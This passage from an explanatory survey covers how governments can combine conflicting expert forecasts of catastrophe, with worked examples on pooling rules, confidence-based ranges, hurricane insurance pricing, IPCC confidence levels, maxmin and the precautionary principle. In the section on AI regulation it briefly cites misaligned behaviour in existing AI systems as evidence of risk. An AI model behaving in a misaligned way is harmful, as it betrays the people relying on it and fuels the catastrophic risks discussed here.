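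Bommier and colleagues accept that their method would then be hard to defend. They reply that experts who disagree this much are probably all at least partly wrong, so a decision-maker should treat the experts' views as a guide to the range of possibilities. This reply is often plausible for catastrophes. For example, the models behind estimates of an Atlantic current collapse leave out processes that all sides consider important.

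But if every expert is wrong, they could be wrong in either direction. Expert 1 might be right that the project can't lose money and Expert 2 might be right that it has an even chance of making 10, in which case it is worth +5. The case for using −5 therefore rests on a preference for caution, not on evidence about the project. That preference may be reasonable if the bad outcome is irreversible, but a government that acts on it should say so, since no expert's forecast supports −5.

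The method still keeps a weaker form of unanimity. If every expert thinks one action is at least as likely as another to reach any given level of outcome, the decision-maker must accept their ranking of the two. The decision-maker can override the experts only when their agreement depends on trading some outcomes against others. Bommier and colleagues conclude that governments should not leave decisions entirely to expert committees, and should ask each expert for a full assessment even when all of them recommend the same action.

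### Agreement outside the experts' own fields

Another reason to discount an agreement is that the experts may have relied on their beliefs about the subjects they know least. Hill gives the example of two economists on a central bank committee, Laura, who specialises in labour, and Ray, who specialises in property. The committee will raise interest rates only if the rise is likely to do limited harm to both the labour and property markets.

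| Chance that harm is limited in | Laura's estimate | Ray's estimate | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The labour market | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| The property market | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Both markets at once | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The economists disagree sharply about each market but agree that the chance of both escaping serious harm is 0.09. Every linear pool therefore also gives 0.09, whatever weights the committee chooses. The geometric mean of their full forecasts gives 0.25, but it too treats each economist as equally expert on both markets. If the committee instead followed each economist in their own field, each market would have a 0.9 chance of escaping serious harm, and the chance that both would escape would be at least 0.8.

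Agreement for incompatible reasons could also hide a catastrophe. Suppose a dam will fail only if there is a great flood and the gates jam. A hydrologist puts the chance of the flood at 90% and of the jam at 10%, while an engineer says the reverse. Both report a 9% risk of failure, and their agreement might reassure a government. But each gets a low figure only by guessing that the event outside their own field is unlikely.

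Hill's rule combines both the experts' beliefs and their confidence in them. It represents each expert by a series of nested sets of probabilities. The smallest set contains only the expert's best guess. Each larger set corresponds to a higher confidence level and reflects only the beliefs the expert holds at least that confidently. Laura's sets grow slowly along the labour dimension, where she is confident, and quickly along the property dimension, where she is less so. Laura and Ray's best guesses contradict each other, but if both set aside enough of their least confident beliefs, their sets overlap. The overlap is a consensus reached by compromise. The version of the rule that averages confidence levels picks the probabilities that require the experts to move up the fewest levels in total.

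Suppose each economist's view gets a weight of 0.75 in their own field and 0.25 in the other's, and their views about the two markets together get almost no weight. The combined probability for each market is then 0.7. Two events that each have a probability of 0.7 must have a joint probability of at least 0.4, so the joint probability rises from 0.09 to that minimum. The original agreement still has some effect, since without it the committee might have multiplied 0.7 by 0.7 and got 0.49.

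If Laura and Ray had good independent grounds for the joint figure, such as a study of past rate rises, their agreement would deserve more weight. Giving each of their joint judgments a weight of 1 lowers the answer to about 0.15. The rule therefore doesn't need to label an agreement as genuine or spurious, because the agreement's influence depends on how confidently the experts hold it. However, someone must supply a weight for every expert on every issue. In the example, the answer ranges from 0.15 to 0.4 depending on a single weight, and an unprecedented event has no track record from which to set that weight.

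### Experts who give ranges

Mongin's impossibility result assumes that everyone has exact probabilities. Danan and colleagues show that letting people give ranges can sometimes avoid it, because ranges can overlap where single numbers differ. They represent each person by a set of probabilities and apply the unanimity condition only to firm preferences, those that hold for every probability in the set. A group can then respect people with different values as long as their sets share at least one probability assignment. The group's own set must lie inside the overlap. If one person says 0–2% and another says 1–5%, the group must stay between 1% and 2%. If one says at most 0.5% and another at least 10%, there is no overlap and the group has to ignore somebody.

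*When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (Nakamura 2025) narrows the escape by letting people regard some probabilities in their range as more plausible than others, which is more realistic than treating them all alike. The group can then give weight to everyone only if they all share a *most* plausible assignment. If two people have nearly identical ranges but slightly different best guesses, the group cannot give weight to both, as in Mongin's result.

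Agreement may not deserve to count even when everyone accepts the same range of probabilities. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, extend unanimity to people who are undecided. Under their condition, if nobody judges the status quo to be at least as good as a reform, the group shouldn't either. In their example, Ann and Bob both put the probability of an event between 20% and 80%. If it happens, the reform gains Ann 30 and Bob loses 70, and if it doesn't, the figures are reversed. At 80% the reform is worth +10 to Ann, and at 20% it is worth +10 to Bob, so neither can firmly judge the status quo to be at least as good. Yet the reform leaves them with a combined loss of 40 whether or not the event happens. Kurata and Nakamura prove that a group following this condition must generally adopt one person's values and ignore everyone else's,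 even if they all have the same range.

Mudekereza (2025), in *Robust Social Planning*, studies a planner who worries that all the available models are wrong. The opening example is a policymaker who has to regulate AI while some experts expect medical advances and others fear human extinction. Under a condition that counts agreement only where people's values coincide, the planner never averages their beliefs and always adopts one person's. This is because the planner regards a blend of two models as a statistical artefact with less support than either model alone. Bommier and colleagues start from the same worry but arrive at a rule that can override every expert, so suspecting that nobody is right doesn't by itself favour any one method.

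These results are less of an obstacle to a government that sets the values itself. Danan and colleagues show that if a group has to follow a unanimous preference only when its members value the outcomes in the same way, the group's probabilities can be any weighted average of the members' probabilities. For the three experts at 0.1%, 1% and 20%, the group's figure can be anywhere from 0.1% to 20%, which includes figures above and below the government's 2% threshold.

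## Should a decision-maker keep the whole range of expert views?

A government that can't justify any single figure between 0.1% and 20% could keep all of its experts' probabilities instead of choosing one. The main reason is that an average hides how far apart the experts are. Elkin (2021), in *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement*, imagines two equally reliable medical experts who put the chance that a treatment reduces symptoms at 0.3 and 0.9. Their average is 0.6, the same as if both had said 0.6. A health minister who sees only the average would probably conclude that the evidence favours the treatment, although one expert expects it to fail.

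Elkin is responding to the philosopher Martin Peterson's work on the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should guard against serious harm even when the science is uncertain. Peterson treats it as a guide to what to believe and includes an "ecumenical principle" that decision-makers must consider every expert's view, not only the most prominent ones. Under the three rules Peterson bases on this, a decision-maker must believe a claim if and only if every expert believes it, may believe it if and only if at least some experts do, and must not believe it if and only if none do. Peterson avoids probabilities because a combined figure could look more precise than the evidence allows.

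Elkin objects that the rule about what a decision-maker may believe defeats its purpose, because a minister could side with two famous experts who believe that a treatment works and ignore ten others who don't. The rules also don't account for how strongly each expert believes something. Elkin would have the minister adopt the union of the experts' probabilities, a set containing every figure that any expert gives. If one expert put the probability that the treatment works at 0.3 and another put it at 0.9, the minister would hold {0.3, 0.9} for the treatment working and {0.1, 0.7} for it failing. This approach includes every expert's view, but one eccentric who said 0.01 would widen the range as much as a hundred careful researchers who said the same.

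Unlike a set containing only the experts' two forecasts, 0.3 and 0.9, the interval between them includes 0.6, which neither expert believes. Using the interval could therefore support an action that looks best only at 0.6. Figures in between can also contradict something the experts agree on. Suppose both think that two patients' responses to the treatment are independent. The chance that both patients improve is then 0.09 for one expert and 0.81 for the other. Averaging the experts' forecasts gives each patient a 0.6 chance of improving and both together a 0.45 chance, but independence would require 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36.

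Keeping the set of expert views also differs from assigning each expert a probability of being right. If the minister thinks each expert has a 50% chance of being right, the chance that the treatment works is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9, which is 0.6 again. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2017), in *Climate Change Assessments*, point out that any weights reduce the views to a single probability. Anyone who wants the spread of opinion to affect the decision has to use it in some other way.

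### More confidence for higher stakes

A set that includes every defensible view may be too wide to be useful, but a narrower set may leave out the correct one. Hill, who also devised the rule for combining experts' confidence, developed the confidence approach, a way to choose how wide the set should be for each decision.

Roussos, Bradley and Frigg (2021), in *Making confident decisions with model ensembles*, explain the approach with a bet on a contestant in a drag competition. The bettor will win or lose £50, so the bet is favourable only if the contestant's chance of winning is above 0.5. The bettor starts with three claims about that chance: that it is 0.42, that it is between 0.3 and 0.5, and that it is between 0.2 and 0.6. As with the economists Laura and Ray, the claims are nested, and the bettor has low confidence in the exact figure, medium confidence in the narrower range and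 high confidence in the wider one. Confidence can't fall as the ranges widen, because a wider claim is true whenever a narrower one inside it is.

The bettor then judges how much is at stake, here placing a £50 loss halfway up a scale from 0 to 1. How much confidence to demand at that level depends on the bettor's cautiousness, which is a personal attitude. If medium confidence is enough, the bettor uses the range from 0.3 to 0.5. If being wrong meant getting shot, the same person would want a wider range. Finally, the bettor applies a rule for deciding with a range, such as maxmin expected utility, which here means assuming a chance of 0.3 and refusing the bet.

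Confidence in a probability reflects how much evidence supports it, so confidence can change while the probability stays the same. Zanetti (2023), in *Confidence in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, notes that new data on frequent, weak events can make experts surer of a model without changing their best estimate of how often those events occur. The paper's approach ranks levels of confidence without putting numbers on them. Analysts of earthquake risk usually give each model a numerical probability of being correct, but the experts they consult often offer only verbal judgments, so the analysts have some freedom in choosing the numbers. Zanetti would instead ask the experts directly how confident they are in different ranges for the final hazard.

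### The price of hurricane insurance

Roussos and colleagues apply the approach to a simplified version of a real problem. Insurers buy hurricane forecasts from modelling firms, and the models disagree about basic science, such as whether Atlantic hurricane activity will return to a quiet phase like that of the 1970s and 1980s. One leading firm averages 13 models. The UK regulator expects insurers to go bust no more than once in 200 years, but the models can be tested against at most 120 years of usable hurricane records.

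In the example, an insurer sells one contract that pays $100,000 if a hurricane strikes Fort Lauderdale in a given year. It must hold $100,000 in reserve, which costs 5% a year, so its minimum price is $5,000 plus the expected payout. Estimates of the chance of a strike from ten models range from 0.61% to 0.92%.

| Method | Probability used | Minimum price |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average of the models | 0.72% | $5,720 |
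| Confidence approach, medium confidence | 0.76% | $5,760 |
| Confidence approach, high confidence | 0.91% | $5,910 |
| Weighted average, doubled for safety | 1.44% | $6,440 |

The table includes the last method because insurers told the researchers that they distrust the averages and inflate them, sometimes crudely. For the confidence approach, the insurer starts with the model with the best record, which gives 0.70%, and adds the others one at a time in order of record. It assigns low confidence to ranges based on up to four models, medium to those based on five to eight, and high to those based on nine or ten. High confidence would have started at eight models, but the modellers had doubts about the eighth, which they had built for a different region.

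The insurer puts the stakes at 0.75, because this contract is its whole business but nobody's life depends on it. Given its cautiousness, it needs medium confidence at those stakes. The narrowest range at that confidence level uses five models and runs from 0.68% to 0.76%. The insurer sets its price using the top of that range.

If the insurer could spread the same reserve over 20 contracts, the minimum price of each would be $970 using the average, $1,010 using medium confidence and $1,690 using doubling. Roussos and colleagues conclude that doubling is needlessly expensive and has no principled basis. The confidence approach also requires someone to decide where medium confidence ends and how much confidence the stakes call for. But it lets an insurer decide once how cautious to be and apply that consistently, so a manager doesn't have to invent a safety factor for each case.

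The method also needs an order in which to add the models. If their records are too short to rank them, analysts can start with one trusted model and add the others by how close their results are, though a closer result doesn't indicate a better model. In the worst case, analysts can have only low confidence even in the full range of results, and a high-stakes decision needs a still wider range, possibly everything from 0 to 1. Forecasts of unprecedented catastrophes are often close to this worst case, and they can differ much more than the hurricane models do. If the insurer used one of the three experts' estimates of 0.1%, 1% and 20%, its minimum price would be $5,100, $6,000 or $25,000 respectively.

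*Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain* (Bradley, 2024) extends the approach to an insurer's whole portfolio. The insurer decides what chance of ruin it will tolerate and how confident it wants to be that the true chance is no higher. That confidence level determines which models it consults, and it holds enough capital to stay within the limit under every one of them. In one example, an insurer that consults three models and tolerates a 0.2% chance of ruin must hold about $10 million. A reinsurer (a company that insures insurers) might be less cautious and use only one of the models. It would need about $8 million, so it could take over some of the risk more cheaply.

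The quality of the evidence also affects the price. If the best estimates of losses from Florida hurricanes and Pakistani earthquakes are the same but the evidence on hurricanes is better, the insurer should charge more for earthquake cover, unless selling both kinds spreads its risks enough to make up the difference. Bradley warns that insurers who took every candidate model into account could set prices that are not commercially viable. A government that guarded against every defensible forecast would have a similar problem, because money spent on one precaution can't be spent on another.

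### How the climate panel reports confidence

The IPCC already attaches both a probability and a level of confidence to many of its findings. It chooses from five confidence levels, from very low to very high, according to how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. It usually expresses probabilities in words with fixed meanings, so "likely" means 66–100%. In its Fifth Assessment Report, published in 2013, the panel had high confidence that doubling the amount of carbon dioxide in the air was likely to eventually warm the world by between 1.5°C and 4.5°C. It had medium confidence that the warming was very unlikely to exceed 6°C, which means a chance of 10% or less.

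Bradley and colleagues show how to turn such findings into nested sets of forecasts. The medium-confidence set contains only forecasts that fit all of these findings. The high-confidence set also includes forecasts that fit the high-confidence findings but not the medium-confidence one. In their illustration, the chance of warming above 6°C is at most 10% at medium confidence and at most 20% at high confidence. The panel published only the 10% figure. A government that would act only if the chance exceeded 15% would take that figure as a reason not to act. But if it needed high confidence, it couldn't rule out that action was worthwhile, because the chance could be as high as 20%.

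When scientists report a result at only one level of confidence, they may seem to be deciding how cautious their readers should be. Bradley and colleagues recommend reporting important results at more than one level and asking policymakers in advance which levels they need. This would make the reports more useful, but readers would still have to fill in some gaps, because the published findings are consistent with many different nested sets and no common scale ensures that "high confidence" means the same thing to different groups of authors.

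### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) addresses the wide disagreement over whether AI will cause human extinction, and proposes another way to show how much an expert knows. Lohn recommends that policymakers who ask for the probability of a catastrophe also ask how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

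If you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, you know that at least one side in six has a star. Your "belief" in rolling a star, in Lohn's technical sense, is therefore 1/6. As many as four sides could have a star, so the "plausibility" of rolling one is 4/6. The gap of 3/6 is your ignorance about the unseen sides. If you had to give a single probability, you might assume that the unseen sides have the same share of stars as the ones you've seen and say 1/3.

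Lohn describes an expert's view of a catastrophe with three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that it will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. Plausibility is 1 minus the certainty that it won't happen. Lohn calculates a probability by dividing the certainty that it will happen by the sum of the two certainties, which leaves out ignorance.

| Case | Certain it will happen (belief) | Certain it won't | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
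|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A star on the die | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 1/3 |
| Expert with good evidence | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Expert with little evidence | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.25 |

Both experts give a probability of 25%, but one has substantial evidence that the catastrophe won't happen and the other has hardly any evidence. A government might reasonably pay for more research if it heard the second view, because new findings could easily change it. However, the two probabilities match only because of the formula. Another common method splits each expert's ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, which leaves the well-informed expert at 25% and moves the other to 49.9%.

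Such assessments are also difficult to combine. Lohn considers two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If they are ignorant about the rest, their combined belief is 32%, because neither has any evidence against a catastrophe. If they instead assign the remaining 85% and 80% to no catastrophe, one standard rule gives a combined belief of 4.2%, while another gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence, which they rarely do in a long-running dispute. Lohn accepts that the choice of rule can lead to strange results. Even if the assessments are not combined, the extra questions are useful because they reveal whether an expert who gives a low number has evidence of safety or merely lacks evidence of danger.

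### Experts who are vague and experts who conflict

Experts can leave a decision-maker uncertain by being vague or by contradicting one another. Gajdos and Vergnaud (2012), in *Decisions with conflicting and imprecise information*, compare three situations.

| Situation | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 50% | 50% |
| Conflict | 25% | 75% |
| Shared vagueness | 25–75% | 25–75% |

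Averaging experts' probabilities hides their disagreement, since two experts who both say 50% give the same average as two whose different figures average to 50%. Keeping the whole interval between the experts' figures avoids this, but it treats experts who conflict like experts who all give that same interval as a vague estimate. Gajdos and Vergnaud cite experiments in which insurance professionals tended to charge more when experts conflicted than when they shared a vague estimate. They prove that, under mild assumptions, a decision-maker who first merges the experts' opinions and then decides using the merged opinion cannot consistently prefer shared vagueness to conflict.

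Their own rule values the action according to each expert and then combines the values, so it is a form of decide-then-aggregate. It has separate settings for aversion to vagueness and aversion to disagreement. Suppose a bet pays 1 if an event happens. If both experts give a range of 25–75%, a decision-maker who is mildly averse to vagueness might narrow it to 40–60% and use the lower end, valuing the bet at 0.4. If instead one expert says 25% and the other says 75%, the same person might let each expert's weight vary between 10% and 90% if they are more averse to disagreement. The least favourable weights then give the bet a value of 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.3. Someone who uses the whole range and assumes the worst has the strongest possible aversion to both, and values the bet at 0.25 in either case.

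Other experiments found that people can also prefer conflict between experts. Researchers asked 61 engineering students in Paris to choose between a certain loss and a gamble that might cost them €1,000, both hypothetical. For each gamble, two experts gave either the same exact probability of loss, the same range 20 percentage points wide, or different exact probabilities 20 points apart. The researchers varied the certain loss to find the amount each student considered as bad as the gamble.

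For gambles with a risk of about 10%, that amount averaged €146 when both experts said 10%, €221 when both said 0–20%, and €102 when one said 0% and the other said 20%. In a second experiment, 63 students in Rotterdam also treated vagueness as worse than conflict at this level of risk. The researchers attribute this to people giving extra weight to an expert who sounds certain. The students also estimated some of the risks directly. When one expert said 80% and the other said 100%, their average estimate was 91%, slightly but significantly above the midpoint. When both experts gave the same range, the students' estimates matched its midpoint.

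Students facing imaginary losses may not behave like officials facing real ones, and how people react to conflicting experts doesn't show how they should react. But the result is worrying for decisions about catastrophes, because an expert who says the risk is zero could reassure people more than the evidence justifies.

### Can a range lead to bad decisions?

A range of expert views doesn't select an action by itself. Elkin suggests two rules that could, maxmin expected utility and maximality. Elkin's version of maximality permits an action only if it is best according to every expert. Because the three experts disagree about the precaution, this version would forbid both buying it and not buying it. The more usual version forbids an action only if some alternative is better on every view, so it permits both.

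Bradley and colleagues reply that decision-makers can also consider other things, such as how much they want to avoid bad outcomes. This is a good reason for experts to report the whole range, but officials must still narrow it or add a rule before they can act. Suppose the government uses the confidence approach with maxmin, starting at the middle estimate of 1% and adding the nearest estimate first. It won't buy the precaution with 1% alone, or after adding 0.1%, but it will after adding 20%. The decision depends on how much confidence the government demands, which politicians should decide, not experts on the hazard.

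Another objection is that learning something can widen the range, an effect philosophers call dilation. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight, and the treatment has a 0.3 or 0.9 chance of working, as before. Everyone gives heads a chance of 0.5. A truthful witness then says that the coin landed heads if the treatment works and tails if it doesn't. The chance of heads must now equal the chance that the treatment works, so it goes from 0.5 to {0.3, 0.9}. If the witness had instead said that the coin landed tails if the treatment works and heads if it doesn't, the range would still have widened, to {0.1, 0.7}.

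This widening of the range can give people a reason to avoid free information. A bet that wins 3 on heads and loses 2 on tails has an expected value of 0.5 before the witness speaks. Afterwards its worst expected value is −0.5 or −1.5, depending on what the witness said, so someone using maxmin would refuse the bet either way and would prefer not to hear the witness. Defenders of ranges reply that the widening makes sense because the coin's result is now tied to a question on which the experts disagree. That justifies the new beliefs but doesn't remove the reason to avoid the witness. A better solution is to commit in advance to taking the bet whatever the witness says, since both experts would give that plan an expected value of 0.5.

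The philosopher Adam Elga argues that people who use ranges can also turn down a certain gain. In his example, applied to the same treatment, one bet loses 10 if the treatment works and wins 15 if it doesn't, and another wins 15 if it works and loses 10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both gains 5 whatever happens. One expert values the first bet at 7.5 and the second at −2.5, while the other values them at −7.5 and 12.5. Someone who judges each bet separately by its worst expected value will therefore refuse both. A person with a single probability would never refuse both, because the first bet is favourable at any probability below 0.6 and the second at any probability above 0.4.

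The natural reply is that someone who knows both bets are coming should judge them as a pair, which is worth 5 on every view. Elga objects that someone who has refused the first bet faces the same choice as someone who was offered only the second, so it is strange to say that only one of them must accept it. This is a serious problem for anyone who must make decisions one at a time, but governments can often avoid it by considering related projects together. If one ministry rejects a sea wall in case the optimistic expert is right, and another rejects coastal housing in case the pessimistic expert is right, the country may miss a combination that would have been worthwhile either way.

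## When should the most pessimistic credible expert decide?

Maxmin expected utility lets whichever expert expects the worst decide. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, gave the rule its standard form, which they published in a journal in 1989. If *P* is the set of probabilities, *p*(*s*) is the probability of state *s*, and *u*(*a*, *s*) is the value of action *a* in that state, the action's score is:

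*V*(*a*) = the minimum, over all *p* in *P*, of Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*)

The decision-maker then picks the action with the highest score. If three experts put the probability of catastrophe at 0.1%, 1% and 20%, doing nothing has an expected utility of −0.1, −1 or −20, and its score is the lowest of these, −20. The precaution scores −2 whichever estimate is used, so the government buys it, and would pay any price below 20.

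Gilboa and Schmeidler show that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions must choose in this way. Two important conditions are that mixing each of two actions with the same guaranteed result never changes which is better, and that a mixture of two equally good actions is at least as good as either. Suppose an urn contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. A bet that pays $100 on red and one that pays $100 on black may look equally unattractive, but half of each guarantees $50, which many people would prefer. The theorem shows that this caution is consistent, but not that a government ought to have it.

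*Objective and Subjective Rationality* gives the pessimist a more limited role, deciding only when the experts disagree. All three experts would buy the precaution at a price below 0.1 and none would above 20, so the pessimist decides only when the price is between 0.1 and 20.

### Between the average and the worst case

The pessimist already has a large influence on the linear pool. The 20% estimate contributes 20 of the 21.1 percentage points in the sum, or about 95% of the pooled probability. One expert at 20% could raise the average of a panel of ten above the 2% threshold even if the other nine all said 0.1%. In the example, averaging and maxmin give different verdicts only if the precaution costs between 7 and 20.

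A government can also compromise by using the Hurwicz criterion, which gives the worst case a weight of α and the best case a weight of 1 − α. Doing nothing is worth −20 at worst and −0.1 at best, so the government should pay 2 for the precaution if α is above about 10%. If α is 50%, it would pay up to 10. However, the middle expert's estimate could rise from 1% to 19% without changing the result.

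Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005) developed the smooth model in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*. It uses every expert's view, applying a function φ to each expert's expected utility and taking a weighted average of the results. If φ is a straight line, this is the linear pool. If φ curves so that bad results count for more, the government is averse to ambiguity. A common choice is φ(*x*) = −e^(−*kx*), where *k* sets the curvature. With equal weights, the most the government would pay is 7.0 when *k* is close to 0, 11.5 when it is 0.1, and 18.9 when it is 1. As *k* grows, that amount approaches 20, the maxmin answer.

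The curvature matters most when the government trusts the pessimist less than the other experts. If the pessimist, whose estimate is 20%, had a weight of 5% and the other two shared the rest equally, the linear pool would be 1.5%, and the government would refuse to pay 2. With *k* at 0.1, it would pay up to 3.2.

### The precautionary principle

The usual argument for listening to pessimists is that governments have often waited too long. Regulators disregarded early warnings about asbestos because nobody had proved that it caused lung disease, and the proof came too late to prevent much of the harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares two influential responses. Under the Rio Declaration, adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference, governments should not put off affordable protection against serious or irreversible environmental damage just because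 the science is unsettled. The Wingspread Statement, written in 1998 by about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists, calls for precautions even when the science has not fully established cause and effect, and places the burden of proof on those who want to carry out the risky activity.

Under the Rio version, the government could not reject the precaution just because two of its experts doubted the danger, but it could still decide that the precaution cost too much. Under the Wingspread version, the 20% expert's warning would probably be enough to justify the precaution, unless supporters of the activity could show that it was reasonably safe.

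The philosopher Hans Jonas proposed a "heuristic of fear", which gives pessimistic forecasts more weight than optimistic ones. Critics object that anyone who systematically discounts reassuring evidence will end up with distorted beliefs. Defenders reply that scientists aim to find the truth while regulators aim to prevent harm, so regulators can reasonably use a different standard. This reply works better if the government applies its caution to its preparations and not to its estimates. It can accept 1% as the best estimate of the probability of catastrophe and still prepare as if it were 20%. If it raises the estimate, nobody can tell how much of the figure is evidence and how much is caution.

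### Conditions for using the worst case

Some writers express the principle as maximin, which compares actions by their worst possible outcomes and ignores probabilities. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2024) explains that maximin and maxmin expected utility coincide when the set *P* rules out no probability. If the government knew nothing about the likelihood of catastrophe, it would pay any price below 100 to avoid a loss of 100. The experts' estimates reduce that limit to 20.

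Maximin can be absurdly cautious. Suppose one action yields 7 in the first scenario and 6 in the second, while another yields 15 and 5. Maximin selects the first action, even if the first scenario is 99% likely. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, therefore recommends it only under four conditions:

- Nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably.
- The decision-makers care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
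- The alternatives could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The threats are realistic.

The three-expert example arguably meets these conditions when the precaution costs 2, but the linear pool favours buying it anyway. At a cost of 15, the linear pool and maxmin would disagree, but the government would probably care about losing 15, so the second condition would fail. Steel argues more generally in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that Gardiner's conditions describe easy decisions, on which many rules agree, so they offer little guidance on hard ones.

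The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of strong precautionary principles, thinks maximin is usually a terrible basis for regulation but can be attractive in four situations. In the first, the worst case is very bad and fairly likely. In the second, it is very unlikely but so bad that removing it is still worth the cost. In the third, very bad outcomes are more likely than moderately bad ones. In the fourth, regulators can't assign probabilities at all, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. Maximizing expected utility leads to the same choice in the first two situations and can also account for the third. Maximin therefore does something ordinary cost-benefit analysis can't only under Knightian uncertainty, and *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* warns that the rule has serious problems even there.

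When experts' estimates of the probability of a catastrophe range from 0.1% to 20%, the probability is only partly known. Whether that calls for special caution depends on why one attends to the worst case. Buchak (2023) distinguishes two reasons in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*. Someone averse to ambiguity decides pessimistically because the probabilities are unclear, and would be less cautious if the experts agreed on 7%. Someone averse to risk gives bad scenarios more weight even when the probabilities are known, and would be just as cautious if the experts agreed.

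### A legal argument about AI

Lawyers have applied maximin to AI. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, addresses an argument in the newsletter AI Snake Oil that governments shouldn't base AI restrictions on extinction risks that nobody can quantify. Tokson replies that governments already regulate climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact probabilities. Tokson argues that when a technology has uncertain costs and benefits and creates a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, governments should choose the policy with the best worst case, which for AI means meaningful regulation now.

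The case for acting without exact numbers is strong, but it doesn't need maximin. According to Tokson, most AI experts in one survey put the risk of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. If so, the median expert's estimate would support many precautions. Tokson also argues that these estimates are informed by evidence, such as misaligned behaviour in existing AI systems and extinctions caused by invasive species. The better that evidence is, the less AI risk resembles a problem where nobody can assign probabilities.

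For maximin to support regulation, the worst result of regulating must also be better than the worst result of not regulating. Stewart points out that slowing AI research might help prevent human extinction or might delay large improvements in millions of lives. Tokson accepts that regulation could be wrong if the lost benefits probably outweighed the harms, but weighing them that way is expected-value reasoning, not maximin.

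In *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, Tomasik uses expected value alone to argue for caution about another transformative technology, molecular nanotechnology. If it works, people could use it for billions of years, so a delay would forfeit relatively little of the benefit, while a disaster could do permanent damage. Tomasik adds that too much caution could let less careful developers get ahead.

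### Disaster on both sides

Sunstein's best-known objection is that precautions carry risks too, so a strong precautionary principle would forbid both acting and not acting. Defenders reply that the principle concerns only serious threats, and that in past cases the dangers of regulating and not regulating were rarely equal. But sometimes both dangers are serious. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, gives the example of energy, where too little precaution about fossil fuels arguably led to the climate crisis, while too much precaution could stifle new technologies.

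Suppose the government's precaution still costs 2 and removes the original danger, but might itself cause an equally large catastrophe.

| Expert | Risk from doing nothing | Risk from the precaution | Value of doing nothing | Value of the precaution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1% | 15% | −0.1 | −17 |
| Second | 1% | 8% | −1 | −10 |
| Third | 20% | 0% | −20 | −2 |
| Linear pool | 7.0% | 7.7% | −7.0 | −9.7 |
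| Worst value | – | – | −20 | −17 |

Ignoring risks below some minimum, such as 5%, doesn't help, because both dangers exceed it. Steel makes this objection to all such minimums. Maxmin does give an answer. It recommends the precaution, even though two of the three experts think the precaution would make things much worse and the linear pool rejects it. If the first expert's estimate of the precaution's risk rose from 15% to 19%, maxmin would reject it too.

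The third expert is the most worried about doing nothing and the first is the most worried about the precaution, so the government can't just defer to the most pessimistic expert. Steel's own solution is proportionality, which requires, among other things, that a version of the principle not recommend against the precautions it recommends. That avoids contradictions, but someone still has to compare the two dangers. When both outcomes are equally bad and irreversible, the usual reason for favouring the pessimist no longer applies, and averaging is easier to defend.

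Pessimism can also be a reason to do nothing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake seems to be dying and the government could add iron acetate. There are three scientific opinions: the treatment would save the lake, the lake will recover anyway, or it will die regardless. The lake's death is worth −12, and harm to animals that drink the treated water is worth −5. If the third and most pessimistic opinion is right, the treatment won't work, and the outcome is −17 with it and −12 without it. Under maximin, the government should therefore leave the lake alone.

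### Does precaution conflict with rational choice?

Martin Peterson, whose rules about belief Elkin criticised, also argues that the precautionary principle is incoherent as a rule for choosing actions. Boyer-Kassem (2017) sets out and disputes this argument in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* Peterson's weakest version of the principle requires a decision-maker to reject an action that is sufficiently more likely than another to cause a catastrophe, if the catastrophes are equally bad and neither is negligibly unlikely. Peterson also assumes that a change in the chance of catastrophe can exactly offset a change in the chances of ordinary outcomes. These assumptions conflict. If one action has a 1% chance of catastrophe and another has a 3% chance but much better ordinary results, the second could be just as good overall, but the decision-maker would still have to reject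 it. Peterson's proof also uses two standard assumptions about rational preferences.

Boyer-Kassem replies that people who accept the principle deny that ordinary benefits can compensate for a catastrophe, so Peterson has assumed what they reject. Peterson's proof also requires a list of possible outcomes, which is often missing when precaution matters most. Stewart shows that a similar conflict remains even if some outcomes are impossible to compare. It arises if even one pair of actions exists in which the action more likely to cause a catastrophe is acceptable. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2018) proves further impossibility results, which show how hard it is to reconcile the principle with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods.

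This is a strong objection to a principle that forbids all such trade-offs, since almost every government accepts some, but not to maxmin expected utility, which allows them. A government using maxmin would refuse to pay 25 for the precaution, even though every expert agrees that refusing makes catastrophe more likely.

Stewart suggests combining trade-offs and caution in two steps. The decision-maker first keeps only the actions that are best on at least one credible view, then applies maxmin to those. The first step would have excluded the emissions cut of 0.575 that neither climate expert recommended. Others have proposed the reverse order, avoiding catastrophe first and then maximising expected utility.

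### Who counts as credible?

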